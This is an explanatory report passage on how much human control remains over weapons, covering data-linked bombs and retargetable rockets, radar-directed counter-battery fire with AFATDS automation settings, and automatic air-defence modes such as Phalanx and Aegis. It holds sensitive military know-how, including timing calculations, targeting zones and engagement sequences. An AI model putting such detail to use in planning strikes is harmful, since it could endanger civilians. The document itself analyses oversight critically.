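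In October 2003, the team directed a live bomb onto a moving M-60 tank. DARPA's *AMSTE Demonstrates Improved Tracking Capability with Live JDAM* (2003) reports three direct hits in eight drops and quotes the programme manager as saying that no weapon missed by more than 10 metres. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 13 metres given in the agency's release a year earlier. The difference hardly matters for a 2,000-pound bomb, but it is a reason to treat the success figures as a sponsor's summary.

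None of these attacks was strictly sensor-to-seeker, because the bombs could not find a target themselves. They followed the radar track, and would have gone to the wrong vehicle if the track had jumped to it. Keeping the track on the right vehicle was difficult in traffic, because radar that detects motion loses a vehicle that stops at a junction and cannot easily separate vehicles that drive close together. For the 2003 test, the team sent 18 military vehicles through a three-hour scenario and, with an operator's help, followed a nominated one for more than 40 minutes. A seeker could catch some tracking mistakes, but it could also make its own when it compares objects near the end of the flight.

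Meanwhile, the Navy was working on a seeker for the same bomb. *Networking Air Power* (Pustam, 2004) describes a $121 million contract under which a fighter's radar would find the target and the aircraft would pass a reference image to the bomb. The crew would choose the target in the cockpit. On the way down, the bomb's software would compare the reference image with the bomb's own image of the target.

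### From the data link trials to the JSOW C-1

The AMSTE trials showed that a surveillance aircraft could steer a bomb. To do this routinely, the services needed a common set of messages for weapons and aircraft from different manufacturers. Until they had one, each weapon used its own kind of data link, according to *NAWCWD engineer leads weapon control to new level*, an article from NAVAIR, the command that develops the US Navy's aircraft and their weapons.

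The Air Force and Navy demonstrated a common set of messages in 2005, with the Army also taking part. Hansen's *Flight showcases future Weapon Data Link Network* reports more than 140 runs across 12 missions. Controllers could use the messages to update a target, assign a new one or abort. The weapons could send back their status and indicate a hit. The releases were simulated, so the trials provide no evidence about the weapons' accuracy.

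A joint trial against ships followed, which NAVAIR planned as a three-year effort costing about $40 million, starting in June 2007. In one three-day series, a Joint STARS aircraft made 13 runs with two Navy fighters, two JSOWs and two target ships. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint STARS demonstrates key network enabled weapons capability* reports that the weapons acknowledged the updates but the hits were only simulated. Drake (2011), in *Joint STARS Test Bed Completes Deployment*, describes later flights in which the surveillance aircraft again sent updates to a JSOW carried by a Navy fighter. Some of these "in flight" weapons were therefore still attached to an aircraft's wing.

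Kelly summarises the trial as 33 successful test runs. The briefing also lists the first update from a surveillance aircraft to a network-enabled weapon in flight and the first retargeting of such a weapon. DARPA had already sent updates from a Joint STARS aircraft to falling bombs in 2002, and had used Link 16 with a JSOW, so the Navy's claim makes sense only if "network-enabled" refers to weapons that use the newer common messages. The trial was new because equipment from four programmes worked together to a shared standard.

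The Navy's first weapon of this kind was the JSOW C-1, an unpowered glide bomb with satellite navigation, an infrared seeker and a Link 16 radio. Radio updates bring it close to a moving ship, and then, in NAVAIR's description, its software autonomously targets a particular point on the ship. This is a full sensor-to-seeker weapon because an outside sensor supplies the ship's position and the seeker guides the final approach.

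Kelly expected the weapon to enter service in 2013, but it seems to have taken until June 2016, according to NAVAIR's *Navy's first network-enabled weapon ready for fleet operations*. In an exercise that year, Navy fighters fired seven, the first few with basic tactics against a moving ship. The crews then brought in a third party to supply targeting data, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy launched JSOW C-1 during exercise Valiant Shield*. The number fired doesn't show how many hit.

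### Who controls a missile after launch

If several aircraft and ships can send messages to one missile, their crews need to know who is in charge of it. The services spent about ten years on this and related problems. Around 100 specialists worked on a 1,400-page change to the Link 16 rules. They submitted it to NATO in June 2010, and NATO approved it in 2012 or 2013. The standard covers messages to weapons, from weapons and between controllers.

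Under its rules, only a weapon's current controller can transfer control of it. If a fighter pilot launches a missile and hands it over to a surveillance crew, that crew can redirect it or pass it on to a destroyer, but the destroyer's crew cannot seize it, even if they prefer a different target. NAVAIR calls this a traceable chain of custody for a lethal weapon. After a mistaken strike, investigators should be able to establish who had control at each moment.

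This is a sensible rule, but the record shows only who could have intervened, not whether that person was looking at the ship, trusted the radar track or had any reason for doubt. The rule could also hinder an abort. If the crew in control lose their radio, a second crew who can see that the missile is heading for the wrong ship have no right to take over and stop it.

A technical standard also did not settle who was responsible for what. In March 2012, after the joint trial had produced its 33 successful runs, Kelly listed the roles and responsibilities of the launching crew, the weapon and the third party among the Navy's near-term challenges, and noted that the document defining them was still in development.

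### The trials of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9B SeaGuardian drone, announced a laboratory demonstration in which the drone's systems supplied updates to network-enabled weapons. *General Atomics pushing in-flight target updates to netted weapons*, a Breaking Defense article paid for by the company, describes the demonstration and compares the method to an archer shooting over a hill while an observer tells the arrow where to land.

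It also describes a fictional attack in which a drone finds enemy ships, a Navy commander authorises three fighters to fire, and the drone sends updates while the ships manoeuvre at high speed. Nobody in the story makes a decision about the missiles after the commander authorises the attack. Elsewhere, the company promotes the drone's software by saying that one operator can run all of an aircraft's sensors and fly several aircraft at once. An operator with that workload may have little attention left for a missile already in flight.

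A month later, during an exercise in the Philippines, the US Army and its contractor redirected a simulated rocket towards a moving target at sea. Lockheed Martin (2025) says this would let the Army hit mobile targets "without an expensive seeker". AMSTE had the same attraction more than 20 years earlier, and the approach is now being applied to artillery rockets.

In the live test, at White Sands in New Mexico in 2026, a HIMARS truck fired a GMLRS, the US Army's standard guided artillery rocket. The rocket received new target data in flight and destroyed a moving target. Militarnyi's *USA* (2026) traces the work to a 2023 trial in which an aircraft carried the radio equipment and imitated the rocket's flight. The guidance link came from work on Patriot interceptors, which already had to communicate with the ground while chasing a moving target.

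Łysoń (2026) explains in *Pocisk leciał, a oni zmienili mu cel. HIMARS właśnie dostał potężną sztuczkę*, an article for a Polish technology site, that artillery officers might use the method to hit an enemy launcher that has fired and driven away, if a drone follows it and its new position reaches the rocket soon enough. The later the message arrives and the further the launcher has gone, the harder the rocket has to turn. Lockheed did not disclose the target's speed, the number of updates or when they arrived, so it is difficult to judge how sharply the rocket had to turn in the test. Łysoń notes that the method also makes the rocket depend on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam.

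The US Army is also buying a missile with a seeker. In September 2026 it gave Lockheed a contract worth up to $1.2 billion for a new version of the Precision Strike Missile that uses several kinds of sensor to find moving vehicles and ships. Naval Today's *Lockheed Martin lands up to $1.2b for missile targeting moving ships* (2026) reports flight tests in March and August, and more planned for 2027.

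DARPA has also pursued the opposite approach to AMSTE. Its *SECTR* describes a programme for cheap seekers that could find fixed and moving targets with "only minimal external support". Such a seeker would keep working when the enemy jams the link, which is a strong military argument for it. But a weapon that seldom needs updates gives its owners less reason to keep open the link that would let them abort an attack.

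### Fire-and-forget missiles, drones and loitering munitions

Several other weapons combine an outside sensor, a radio link and a seeker in different ways, and people often treat them as one category. The table compares them by what happens after launch.

| Weapon | Outside data after launch | What finds the target at the end | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile without a link | None | The seeker | Nothing |
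| Linked weapon without a seeker | Target positions | The outside sensor, often with an operator's help | Redirect or abort while the link works and the weapon can turn |
| Sensor-to-seeker weapon | Target positions, sometimes a list of nearby objects | The seeker, near the updated position | Redirect or abort while the link works and the weapon can turn |
| Remotely piloted drone | A pilot's commands | The pilot, through the drone's camera | Steer, hold fire or turn back while the link works |
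| Loitering munition | Depends on the model | An operator or the seeker, after a search | Depends on the model |

A fire-and-forget missile needs no further help from the crew that launched it. Like air-to-air missiles that lock on after launch, the radar-guided missiles in Defense Update's *Active Radar / Milimeter Wave* search for a matching signal, which may simply be the strongest one in the area. This makes them vulnerable to decoys, so they sometimes need a person to verify the target. The term "fire and forget" can mislead, because a surveillance crew may continue to direct the missile after the launch crew has finished its part. Cannon uses the term for a missile that locks on after launch, and missiles of that kind can also receive updates.

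The link to a remotely piloted drone carries the continuing decisions of a pilot, who watches the target and steers. Losing the link normally means losing the pilot's judgement, though some newer drones can still finish an attack on their own when jamming cuts them off. In a sensor-to-seeker attack, the link may carry only a position calculated by a radar.

Loitering munitions circle over an area and wait, so a crew can launch one before anyone has found a target. The Army missiles in Cannon's briefing included a planned loitering model with its own laser-based seeker and a two-way radio. A sensor-to-seeker attack differs substantially because it normally begins with a target that somebody has already nominated. In an attack on a ship, for example, a commander has already chosen the ship, though it may be hard to find again.

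### Does the link give people more control?

Supporters of data links can argue that the links add human control, because nobody can recall a missile without one. This is correct but incomplete. If a commander learns that a passenger ship has sailed into the area, a link provides a chance to prevent a disaster that would otherwise be unavoidable.

But the argument compares linked missiles only with unlinked ones. Armed forces also want linked missiles to replace attacks in which a crew stays close to the target and watches it. Britton and colleagues hoped their method would allow attacks from a safe distance that "currently require close-in, operator in the loop support". In such cases, the link replaces a pilot's continuous attention with a chance to interrupt the attack. The pilot is much safer, which may well justify the change, but people have less control over the attack.

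What the link carries also matters. If software tracks a ship and automatically sends its position to the missile every few seconds, the missile may receive dozens of updates without any human intervention. Even a change of target need not involve a person. Kelly describes Navy plans for weapons that would coordinate "semi-autonomously" and redistribute targets among themselves in flight, so that an attack would need fewer missiles.

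Aborts are more prominent in the lists of benefits than in the test results. Kelly puts "in-flight abort" on the first page of the briefing, but the briefing's list of achievements from the joint trial includes only updates and retargeting. Hansen also says the 2005 messages made aborts possible, but then reports results about status messages and hit indications. The services may have tested aborts many times without publicising it, but the published record gives little idea of how quickly a controller can recognise a mistake and stop a missile in realistic conditions.

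Designers must also decide what a missile does when it receives no signal. The Navy's requirements for a new anti-ship weapon in Kelly's briefing include "Network enabled / not network dependent", which means that the missile should be able to continue its attack without the network. If jamming blocks an abort message, such a missile continues towards its target as if no one had sent the message. The Navy could instead require the missile to abort unless a controller confirms the target shortly before the seeker makes its selection. The link would then provide a real human check, but an enemy could defeat the missile by jamming its radio.

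## Counter-battery fire directed by radar

Every check on a counter-battery attack with ordinary shells must happen before firing, while the enemy crew may already be preparing to leave. This time pressure led armies to automate counter-battery work early. Machines first located the enemy gun, and later also sorted the detections and prepared the order to fire.

### Before radar

When artillery began firing from behind hills and woods, its opponents could no longer see it. In the First World War, airmen looked for hidden guns and photographed them. On the ground, flash-spotting teams at separate posts measured the direction of a muzzle flash, and the gun lay where their lines crossed on the map. Sound-ranging teams set out a row of microphones and compared when the bang reached each one to locate the gun.

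Sound ranging locates a gun by comparing when its sound reaches different microphones. Suppose the bang reaches one microphone half a second before it reaches another. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the gun is about 170 metres closer to the first microphone. The positions that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A second pair of microphones gives a second curve, and the gun is where the two cross.

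These methods were slow. The sound of a gun 10 km away takes 29 seconds to arrive, and someone then had to measure the recording. Photographs took longer. The delay was tolerable while guns stayed in the same pits for days. Counter-battery staffs kept records of the batteries they had located and sometimes left one alone for a while, because they would have to find it again if it moved. They therefore had to decide when to attack a battery as well as locate it.

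### Working back from the shell to the gun

In the Second World War, operators of anti-aircraft radars near the front noticed that they could track mortar bombs. A mortar fires steeply upwards, so its bomb soon rises into the radar's view. The bomb's path is close to a parabola, the curve an object follows under gravity alone, so a few measurements are enough to reconstruct it.

Suppose a radar detects a bomb 475 metres above the ground. Two seconds later the bomb is 200 metres further along and 743 metres up. It is moving horizontally at 100 metres a second, and between the two sightings it climbed at an average of 134 metres a second. Gravity slows the climb by 9.8 metres a second every second, so at the first sighting the bomb was climbing at about 144 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance, its height t seconds before that sighting was:

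height = 475 − 144t − 4.9t²

This is zero when t is about three, so the mortar fired about three seconds before the first sighting and stands 300 metres back along the bomb's track. A straight line through the two sightings would have placed the mortar about 55 metres too far back.

Operators did much of this work on early radars. On the British Green Archer, the operator watched for a mortar bomb to cross a thin, fan-shaped beam, tilted the antenna upwards and waited for the bomb to cross the beam again. A simple computer then worked out the mortar's position from the two crossings.

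Long-range guns were harder to locate. A howitzer often fires at a low angle, so hills may hide the shell until it is well away from the gun. The shell also reflects radar signals poorly. Air resistance and wind pull its path away from a parabola, and it comes down more steeply than it went up. No short formula describes such a path, so a computer has to work backwards in small steps, allowing for drag at each one.

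Ground height also matters more for howitzers than for mortars. If the weapon stands on a 50-metre rise and the computer assumes flat ground, the calculated position will be off by about 30 metres for a mortar firing at 60 degrees and by nearly 140 metres for a howitzer firing at 20 degrees. Modern radars look up the height in a digital map, but the U.S. Army's 2015 manual still lists correcting it from a contour map among the operator's duties, "when required".

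Digital computers made the full calculation practical in the 1970s, when the American company Hughes Aircraft developed the Firefinder radars. The smaller AN/TPQ-36 and the longer-ranged AN/TPQ-37 preceded the AN/TPQ-53, which the US Army uses now. The radars steer their beams electronically, so they can search a wide strip of sky and track a shell without an operator tilting the antenna.

The Firefinder radars saw little use before the Iraq war but heavy use during it. According to the military news site StrategyPage (2006), they were very effective there, but overwork, a shortage of spare parts and enemy countermeasures were giving them a bad reputation, and they often failed to detect incoming mortar fire. The site reported that troops could fire back three to four minutes after a shell was detected, or sooner if they were experienced, though the mortar might have moved by then.

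### Choosing in advance which guns matter

A radar in a big battle may detect more guns than the artillery can attack. The staff therefore draw zones on the map to tell the radar's computer which detections to send first. The critical friendly zone and the censor zone, described earlier, are two of the four kinds of zone.

| Zone | Where the staff draw it | What the radar does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical friendly zone | Around friendly troops or a place they must protect | Requests fire on any gun whose shell will land there, at top priority |
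| Call-for-fire zone | Around a suspected enemy gun position | Requests fire on any gun that fires from there, at second priority |
| Artillery target intelligence zone | Around enemy ground that the commander wants to watch | Reports the gun ahead of ordinary detections, without requesting fire |
| Censor zone | Usually around friendly guns | Reports nothing fired from there |

A commander can give a call-for-fire zone top priority. The zones have to match the plan of battle, so the staff also decide which events will switch each one on and off. A zone around a river crossing, for example, might become active when the first troops reach the bank. Older radars could keep only nine zones active at a time, while under the Army's 2015 manual the staff can enter up to 1,000. Drawing more zones does not make them more accurate, because each is a guess about where the enemy's guns will be, and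 someone has to redraw it when the guns move.

Zones can also shorten the checks that follow a detection. The U.S. Army's 2002 field manual, in a passage on brigades fighting without a clear front line, states that call-for-fire zones "may be pre-cleared to facilitate target attack". The staff would presumably check the area for friendly troops and other restrictions beforehand rather than after each detection. For brigades with a front line, the manual recommends matching the boundary between two radars' areas to a line beyond which artillery can fire freely. This too would remove the need to clear detections before firing.

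Pre-clearance authorizes fire into a zone in advance. It can work well if the main danger is hitting friendly troops, because commanders know roughly where their own units are and can order them to stay out. It works less well for civilians, who do not know that the zone exists. A farmer who returns to feed the animals an hour after the staff approved the zone is at risk, because nobody will reconsider the decision unless the procedure requires it.

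The 2015 manual, which replaced the 2002 one, requires clearance even on quickfire channels, but it still allows a commander some latitude to clear areas beforehand. According to Gonzalez, fast counterfire depends mainly on "creating a permissive environment for fires".

### One minute in the command post

The fullest published account of what happens next is a 1998 article in the Army journal *Field Artillery* by Captain Robert Kirby and Chief Warrant Officer Robert Nelson, two trainers at the US Army's National Training Center in California. They describe a good battalion command post. The equipment has changed since then, but the decisions are still recognisable.

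A radar's request for fire appears on a computer screen. The operator shouts "Fire Mission!" and reads out the target's number, position and type and the time of receipt. Three officers then plot the position simultaneously:

- The battle captain, who runs the command post, checks whether firing there would break any restriction on the map, such as a boundary with another unit. If not, the captain calls out that the target is clear.
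- The intelligence officer compares the position with what the staff know about the enemy and announces which unit has probably fired.
- The fire direction officer repeats the check for restrictions, then works out which battery can reach the target and is free to fire.

The operations officer listens to the answers and approves the mission if the target fits the commander's guidance, the position is clear, a battery is available and no other task has priority. The officer then gives the command to fire, and the computer operator sends the order to the battery.

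Kirby and Nelson wanted all this done within a minute, from when the radar's message arrived to when the order was sent. They called that "a tough standard" but thought well-trained units could meet it. A detection outside the priority zones goes through a similar drill, with more attention to clearance because the gun could be anywhere in the radar's search area.

The staff save time by deciding how much to fire before they know where the enemy gun will be. In the trainers' sample plan, a howitzer battalion fires six volleys of cluster shells at each gun position the radar reports. With 18 howitzers, that is 108 shells for one detection. The operations officer approves every attack, but a standing order sets the number of shells. An officer with a minute to approve a mission is unlikely to reconsider that number unless something looks odd.

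The staff may not find out what the shells hit. According to Kirby and Nelson, the intelligence officer keeps a running total of enemy guns the battalion may have destroyed, based on how quickly it fired and what its shells usually do. Without a report from someone who can see the target, the total is only an estimate. If a battalion routinely fires at positions the enemy has already left, its records may look much the same as those of a battalion that hits its targets.

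### The AFATDS settings

The computers in that command post relayed messages, and people did the three checks. Their replacement, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), could do much more. The Army first fielded this artillery software in the mid-1990s, and the brigade's radar operators and batteries use it in the earlier howitzer example.

*AFATDS* (Boutelle and Filak, 1996) describes software that compares each target with the commander's priorities and moves important ones to the front of the queue. Older systems handled targets in order of arrival. The software checks whether an attack would break a restriction, then compares the available weapons by condition, ammunition and likely effect, and generates an order to fire. In performance tests, it processed missions in 10 to 50 per cent of the time the Army's training standards allowed. The software could therefore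 do most of what the three officers did, and some of what the operations officer did.

Operators can set the points and conditions at which the process must stop for a human decision. A commander can approve every mission, or, Boutelle and Filak write, missions that meet certain criteria can go forward automatically "without human intervention". A unit could switch between these arrangements by editing a menu, so the system's design does not determine whether a human is "in the loop" or "out of the loop".

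The second setting is a fairly pure form of advance permission, but it only permits forwarding an order. The gun crew could still hold their fire, but in practice they would have little reason to. They would see a coordinate and a fire order on a screen, much as if an officer had approved the mission, and would have less information about the target than the software had.

Boutelle and Filak describe what the software could do, and both had a stake in it. Boutelle was the Army's project manager for the system, and Filak worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, a contractor. They wrote just after the Army approved production, so their article is not evidence of how units used the settings in battle.

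Evidence from the next few years is mostly about whether the software worked. In the same issue of *Field Artillery*, Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Beley described a large trial at the National Training Center in March 1997. Engineers kept changing the software until the exercise began, and the battalion was loading a new version as it prepared to fight. Operators lost time on unexpected faults and became less confident in the system. A unit in that position would probably not let the computer send missions to the guns by itself, even if the menu allowed it. The Army froze the software 60 days before a later exercise so that soldiers could learn to trust it.

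The Army's written procedures also call for more human involvement than the software requires. Nearly twenty years after AFATDS appeared, the 2015 manual still assigned the counterfire section to match targets to weapons and clear missions. Procedures are weak evidence of practice because a busy unit may take shortcuts, but they make it hard to argue that fully automatic forwarding became the Army's normal method merely because the option existed.

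### Where the minutes go

In a modern example from Ezekannagha's 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, a radar detects an enemy launcher 50 km from an American rocket launcher. Soldiers need "at best" one to two minutes to validate the detection, make sure that the rocket will not endanger friendly aircraft or troops, approve the mission and transmit it. The rocket then takes about a minute to reach the target, for a total of two to three minutes. This is probably optimistic, since the rocket would have to average more than 800 metres a second and the American launcher would already have to be loaded and in position.

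Whether faster processing helps depends on how long the enemy stays in place. The table uses Ezekannagha's figures to show whether the rocket would arrive in time. It includes a hypothetical case in which the checks and messages take no time.

| Enemy leaves after | No processing time | One minute of processing | Two minutes of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
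| 90 seconds | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 2½ minutes | In time | In time | Too late |
| 4 minutes | In time | In time | In time |

Even perfect automation would not catch a crew that leaves within a minute, because the rocket would still be in the air. A staff that does every check can hit a crew that stays for more than three minutes. The case for removing people therefore depends on crews that leave between one and three minutes after the radar detects them. There may be many of these, since crews that know about counter-battery radar will try to leave quickly, but the advantage of automation disappears if they learn to leave in 50 seconds. At longer ranges the flight takes longer and the radar is less accurate, which is partly why Gonzalez considers this kind of counterfire impractical for artillery in a corps's deep area, far behind the enemy's front.

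Ezekannagha does not say how much of the one to two minutes each of the four tasks takes. The tasks need different amounts of human judgement. Validation and approval require someone to decide whether the target is real and worth attacking. Keeping rockets and aircraft apart mostly requires knowing where the aircraft are, and transmission requires no judgement.

In Kirby and Nelson's drill, the operations officer gives the decision as a spoken command at the end of the checks. The command can hardly take more than a few seconds of the minute, so removing the officer would save very little time. It would also remove the only person who hears all three answers and can say no.

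Airspace can cause much longer delays. Ezekannagha explains that the staff who coordinate artillery cannot clear a mission alone, because helicopters, drones and jets from other units use the same airspace. If there is a conflict, they have to change the mission or wait. Clearing the airspace slows counterfire greatly when information about aircraft is spread across several systems or when someone updates it by hand. Every handover of information also takes time and can introduce an error, and a damaged network or an extra level of approval can extend the process well beyond a few minutes.

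Armies can reduce both kinds of delay without automating any part of target selection. Gonzalez recommends better planning. Beyond a boundary called the fire support coordination line, artillery has to coordinate its fire with the air commander, which is slow unless the staff have reserved airspace beforehand. Gonzalez would draw the line at the front edge of the division's area, so that most counterfire lands on the near side of it. DARPA's remedy is software called ASTARTE, which maps the airspace in real time and warns firing units about conflicts.

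Much of the delay in counterfire consists of people waiting for other people to answer a radio, so a commander who blames human decision-making may be mistaken about the cause. An army that automated the airspace picture could get most of the speed it wanted while keeping the operations officer, at least when the officer's decision was easy.

### What a coordinate leaves out

A radar fix shows where a weapon was when it fired but, as Ezekannagha points out, not what surrounds that point or whether the weapon is still there. The weapon might have been in an open field or between two apartment blocks. Its crew may have moved it since, leaving residents exposed to the return fire.

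The fix is also approximate. A typical modern radar places half of its fixes within about 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the range, which for a gun 30 km away is 90 to 120 metres from its true position. This error mainly wastes shells in a desert, but in a town the gun could be in the next street.

The US Army's TITAN, a ground station that combines data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, could add other intelligence to a radar fix before the counterfire staff act on it. Ezekannagha expects this to make the decision faster and better informed, and it might well do so if the other intelligence is recent. A satellite picture taken that morning may show that a building is a school, but not whether the launcher is still parked behind it.

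Sometimes the radar detects something other than a gun. Sergeant First Class Scott Rogers served from December 1995 with an American radar battery in Bosnia, where NATO troops were enforcing a peace agreement. In *Field Artillery*, he recalls that over ten months the battery had to work out several thousand times whether the radar had detected a weapon or something else. The radar could detect almost anything in the air that was at least the size of a heavy machine-gun bullet.

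Rogers calls the mistaken detections "unwanted" rather than "false" because the radar had tracked a real moving object, unlike the nonexistent guns in the 2015 tests of the newer radar. Some of the unwanted detections were aircraft. In January 1996, pilots flying under low cloud navigated by following power lines, and the radar kept reporting weapons along the lines. Others were cars on nearby roads, which the radar picked up through energy leaking from the sides of its beam. Near the town of Brcko, detections came from guns fired into the air at riverside weddings almost every Saturday night. Over cities such as Sarajevo, some detections had no explanation.

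In the most worrying false detection, the radar reported an American helicopter hovering over a NATO inspection as fire from beside a weapons store belonging to one of the Bosnian factions. The analyst judged the detection credible because the predicted weapon was of a type kept there, its range fitted, and the predicted impact was near a sensitive town. The brigade identified the helicopter after half an hour of anxious checking.

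The human analyst accepted this detection as a good target, as would a computer that checked zone, range and weapon type. This counts against the simple claim that people are better at spotting mistakes. The procedure made the difference by requiring confirmation from outside the radar system before anyone began clearing a mission to fire. Soldiers had time to ask by radio whether anybody had seen an explosion or knew of a flight in the area. In a major war, a real enemy battery could have fired and left many times over in the same half hour.

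Rogers's battery used a method that would be hard to reduce to a rule. The staff asked whether an attack made sense in the local political situation, whether two radars had reported the same thing, and whether several shots had come from one spot, as they would from a heavy weapon. They also knew that each test could mislead them. Rogers warns that a light truck carrying men and a small mortar could look like a passing car. When unwanted detections became too common, a unit could change its rules to require confirmation from another source before a radar report counted as a target.

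So many false alarms also created the opposite danger to automation bias, because tired staff may dismiss a real detection after several hundred false ones. Rogers's answer was to treat every detection thoroughly, which is sound advice but hard to keep up for ten months.

Training was slow to reflect this experience. At an exercise in Germany in mid-1997, meant to prepare soldiers for peacekeeping, the trainers still treated radar detections as clear-cut events. Counterfire looks routine in such an exercise because every detection is a real gun, and the staff only has to shoot before it leaves. In Bosnia the radar messages had the same format, but deciding what they meant was the hard part of the job.

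### Drones over the gun line

Since 2022, Russian and Ukrainian forces have used drones on a large scale to find each other's guns and correct artillery fire. They also attack guns directly with small piloted drones and loitering munitions such as the Russian Lancet. Unlike a radar fix, a drone can show its operator whether the howitzer is still there, whether there are houses beside it and, after the attack, whether the shells hit anything.

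A drone may also find a gun that has not yet fired. The US Army calls attacks on such guns proactive counterfire and has long wanted more of them. Major General Leo Baxter, then head of its artillery school, reported in *Field Artillery* that they made up more than half of the counterfire missions in a simulated battle in November 1997. Proactive attacks avoid some of the time pressure in Ezekannagha's example. The enemy crew has not yet fired and may not be about to leave, so the staff sometimes has time to check the target again.

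With an attack drone, one operator may find the gun, confirm what it is and hit it. This can involve more human judgement than radar-directed artillery, because the operator is still watching the target in the last seconds and can turn the drone away if a bus stops next to it. That is true only while the radio link works and a person is steering.

Radar is still needed when drones are available because it covers a wide area, even in darkness and cloud. A drone's camera sees only a small part of that area, and bad weather can ground the drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h also needs nine minutes to reach a gun 15 km away, three times as long as Ezekannagha's entire sequence. Unless a drone is already nearby when the gun fires, a staff that wants to hit back within three minutes will have to act on the radar's coordinate alone.

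## Air defence: intercepting faster than people can decide

Navies and air-defence units have gone further than artillery units in letting machines fire without a person approving each shot. The main reason is that a warship's crew may lose the ship if it takes too long, while a slow counter-battery staff usually loses its chance to hit a gun.

### How the seconds run out

Many anti-ship missiles fly only a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of the way. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at a height of three metres only when it is within about 25 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 83 seconds, and one travelling at 700 metres a second covers it in about 36.

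The crew has only part of that time to decide. Suppose that the ship's radar and computers need ten seconds to establish a steady track and identify the attacker, that its interceptor missiles average 900 metres a second, and that the crew want to hit the attacker at least 5 km away. The slower attacker reaches that distance 67 seconds after the radar first detects it. The interceptor needs nearly six seconds to get there, so the crew must launch it within 61 seconds of detection. After the ten seconds for tracking and identification, they have 51 seconds to decide. Against the faster attacker, they have 13 seconds.

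Interceptors sometimes miss, so a prudent crew will want time for a second shot. If they need three seconds to see that the first shot failed, they have to launch the first interceptor earlier so that it meets the attacker further out.

| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 83 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Latest launch for a single shot | 61 seconds | 23 seconds |
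| Time left to decide, single shot | 51 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Latest first launch that allows a second shot | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time left to decide, with a second shot in reserve | 40 seconds | None |

Against the faster missile, even a machine that fired immediately would be two seconds too late to leave time for a second shot if the first missed. If four fast missiles arrive together, one officer approving a single shot at each has about three seconds per decision.

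Ten seconds for tracking and identification is a reasonable guess. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) collects published figures on 28 systems, including response times of five or six seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, 10 to 12 for the Russian Buk-M2 and about 15 for the Chinese HQ-9. Many of the figures come from manufacturers and the trade press, and Watts and Bode warn that such material is sometimes vague or contradictory.

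Some targets are slower. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 km/h needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, if the radar picks it up that far away. In that time, an officer could consult someone and approve each shot. The argument from speed therefore supports automatic fire against fast targets such as missiles, but not against every target.

### From radar echo to interception

Automatic air defence is older than the debate about it. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) trace the technology to the Mark 56, which American engineers invented during the Second World War. They found that at least 89 countries had such systems and concluded that radars and computers had improved greatly while the operating principle had stayed the same.

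The machine first tracks an object by measuring its position repeatedly with radar and calculating its course and speed. It then classifies the object, mostly by that course and speed. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the computer of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence, checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. The computer treats anything heading for the ship at a speed in that range as a target, because it does not check whether the object is a missile.

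To keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of this category, crews can load known flight paths into the system and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Many larger systems also send a radio challenge, known as "identification, friend or foe" (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that in practice IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. One that gives no valid answer may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Close-in guns like the Phalanx usually lack IFF.

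The computer then ranks the threats. A close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent one first. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors. People set this rule in advance, and no officer could apply it rocket by rocket in a large barrage.

Assigning weapons means choosing which launcher will engage which target. In the older arrangement, a battery used its own radar and launchers. The US Army's newer network, IBCS, can connect a radar in one place to a launcher in another. If one kind of interceptor is running short, the network's software can work out which targets a different kind could reach. The Army approved IBCS for full production in 2023, and Poland declared its own IBCS network fully operational in December 2025. The surveys of 2017 and 2021 describe each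 system separately, so they understate how much of the choice of weapon now happens in software outside the battery.

A person used to stay involved until the end of an engagement. Watts and Bode describe how an operator of the British Rapier could use a joystick to keep a telescope's crosshairs on the aircraft while a computer steered the missile along the line of sight. Sea Ceptor replaced Sea Wolf, Rapier's naval contemporary, and is a sensor-to-seeker weapon because it has a two-way data link and a seeker.

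In automatic mode, the Phalanx detects an attacker at about ten miles, locks on with a second radar at about five and opens fire at about two. It keeps firing until it registers a kill, then moves to the next target or stops. If the attacker is flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 16 seconds to intervene between lock-on and the first round. At 700 metres a second, the crew has about seven seconds, and the attacker is less than five seconds away when the gun opens fire.

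### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

In manual mode, a person selects the target and gives the order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the machine does everything up to the launch and then waits for approval. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the conditions unless somebody stops it. Most large systems offer more than one mode, so it is hard to tell who decided to fire just from knowing which system was used.

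| System | When a person must approve | When the system is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch gun | The operator identifies a boat or helicopter by camera and orders fire | The crew switch the mode on, watch, and can override |
| Aegis, a warship's radar and missile system | Operators identify contacts, and the captain decides whether to fire | The crew supervise defence against anti-ship missiles and can stop it |
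| Patriot, a land-based missile system | Operators check the computer's classification and approve the launch | Operators monitor the engagement and can override |
| Iron Dome, a land-based defence against rockets | Operators approve interceptions the computer recommends | Operators supervise and can stop the system |

The US Navy reserves the full automatic mode of Aegis for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. This restriction matters because few harmless objects look like a low, fast missile aimed at the ship. Aircraft are harder to tell apart, and the Navy wanted a person to decide whether to engage them.

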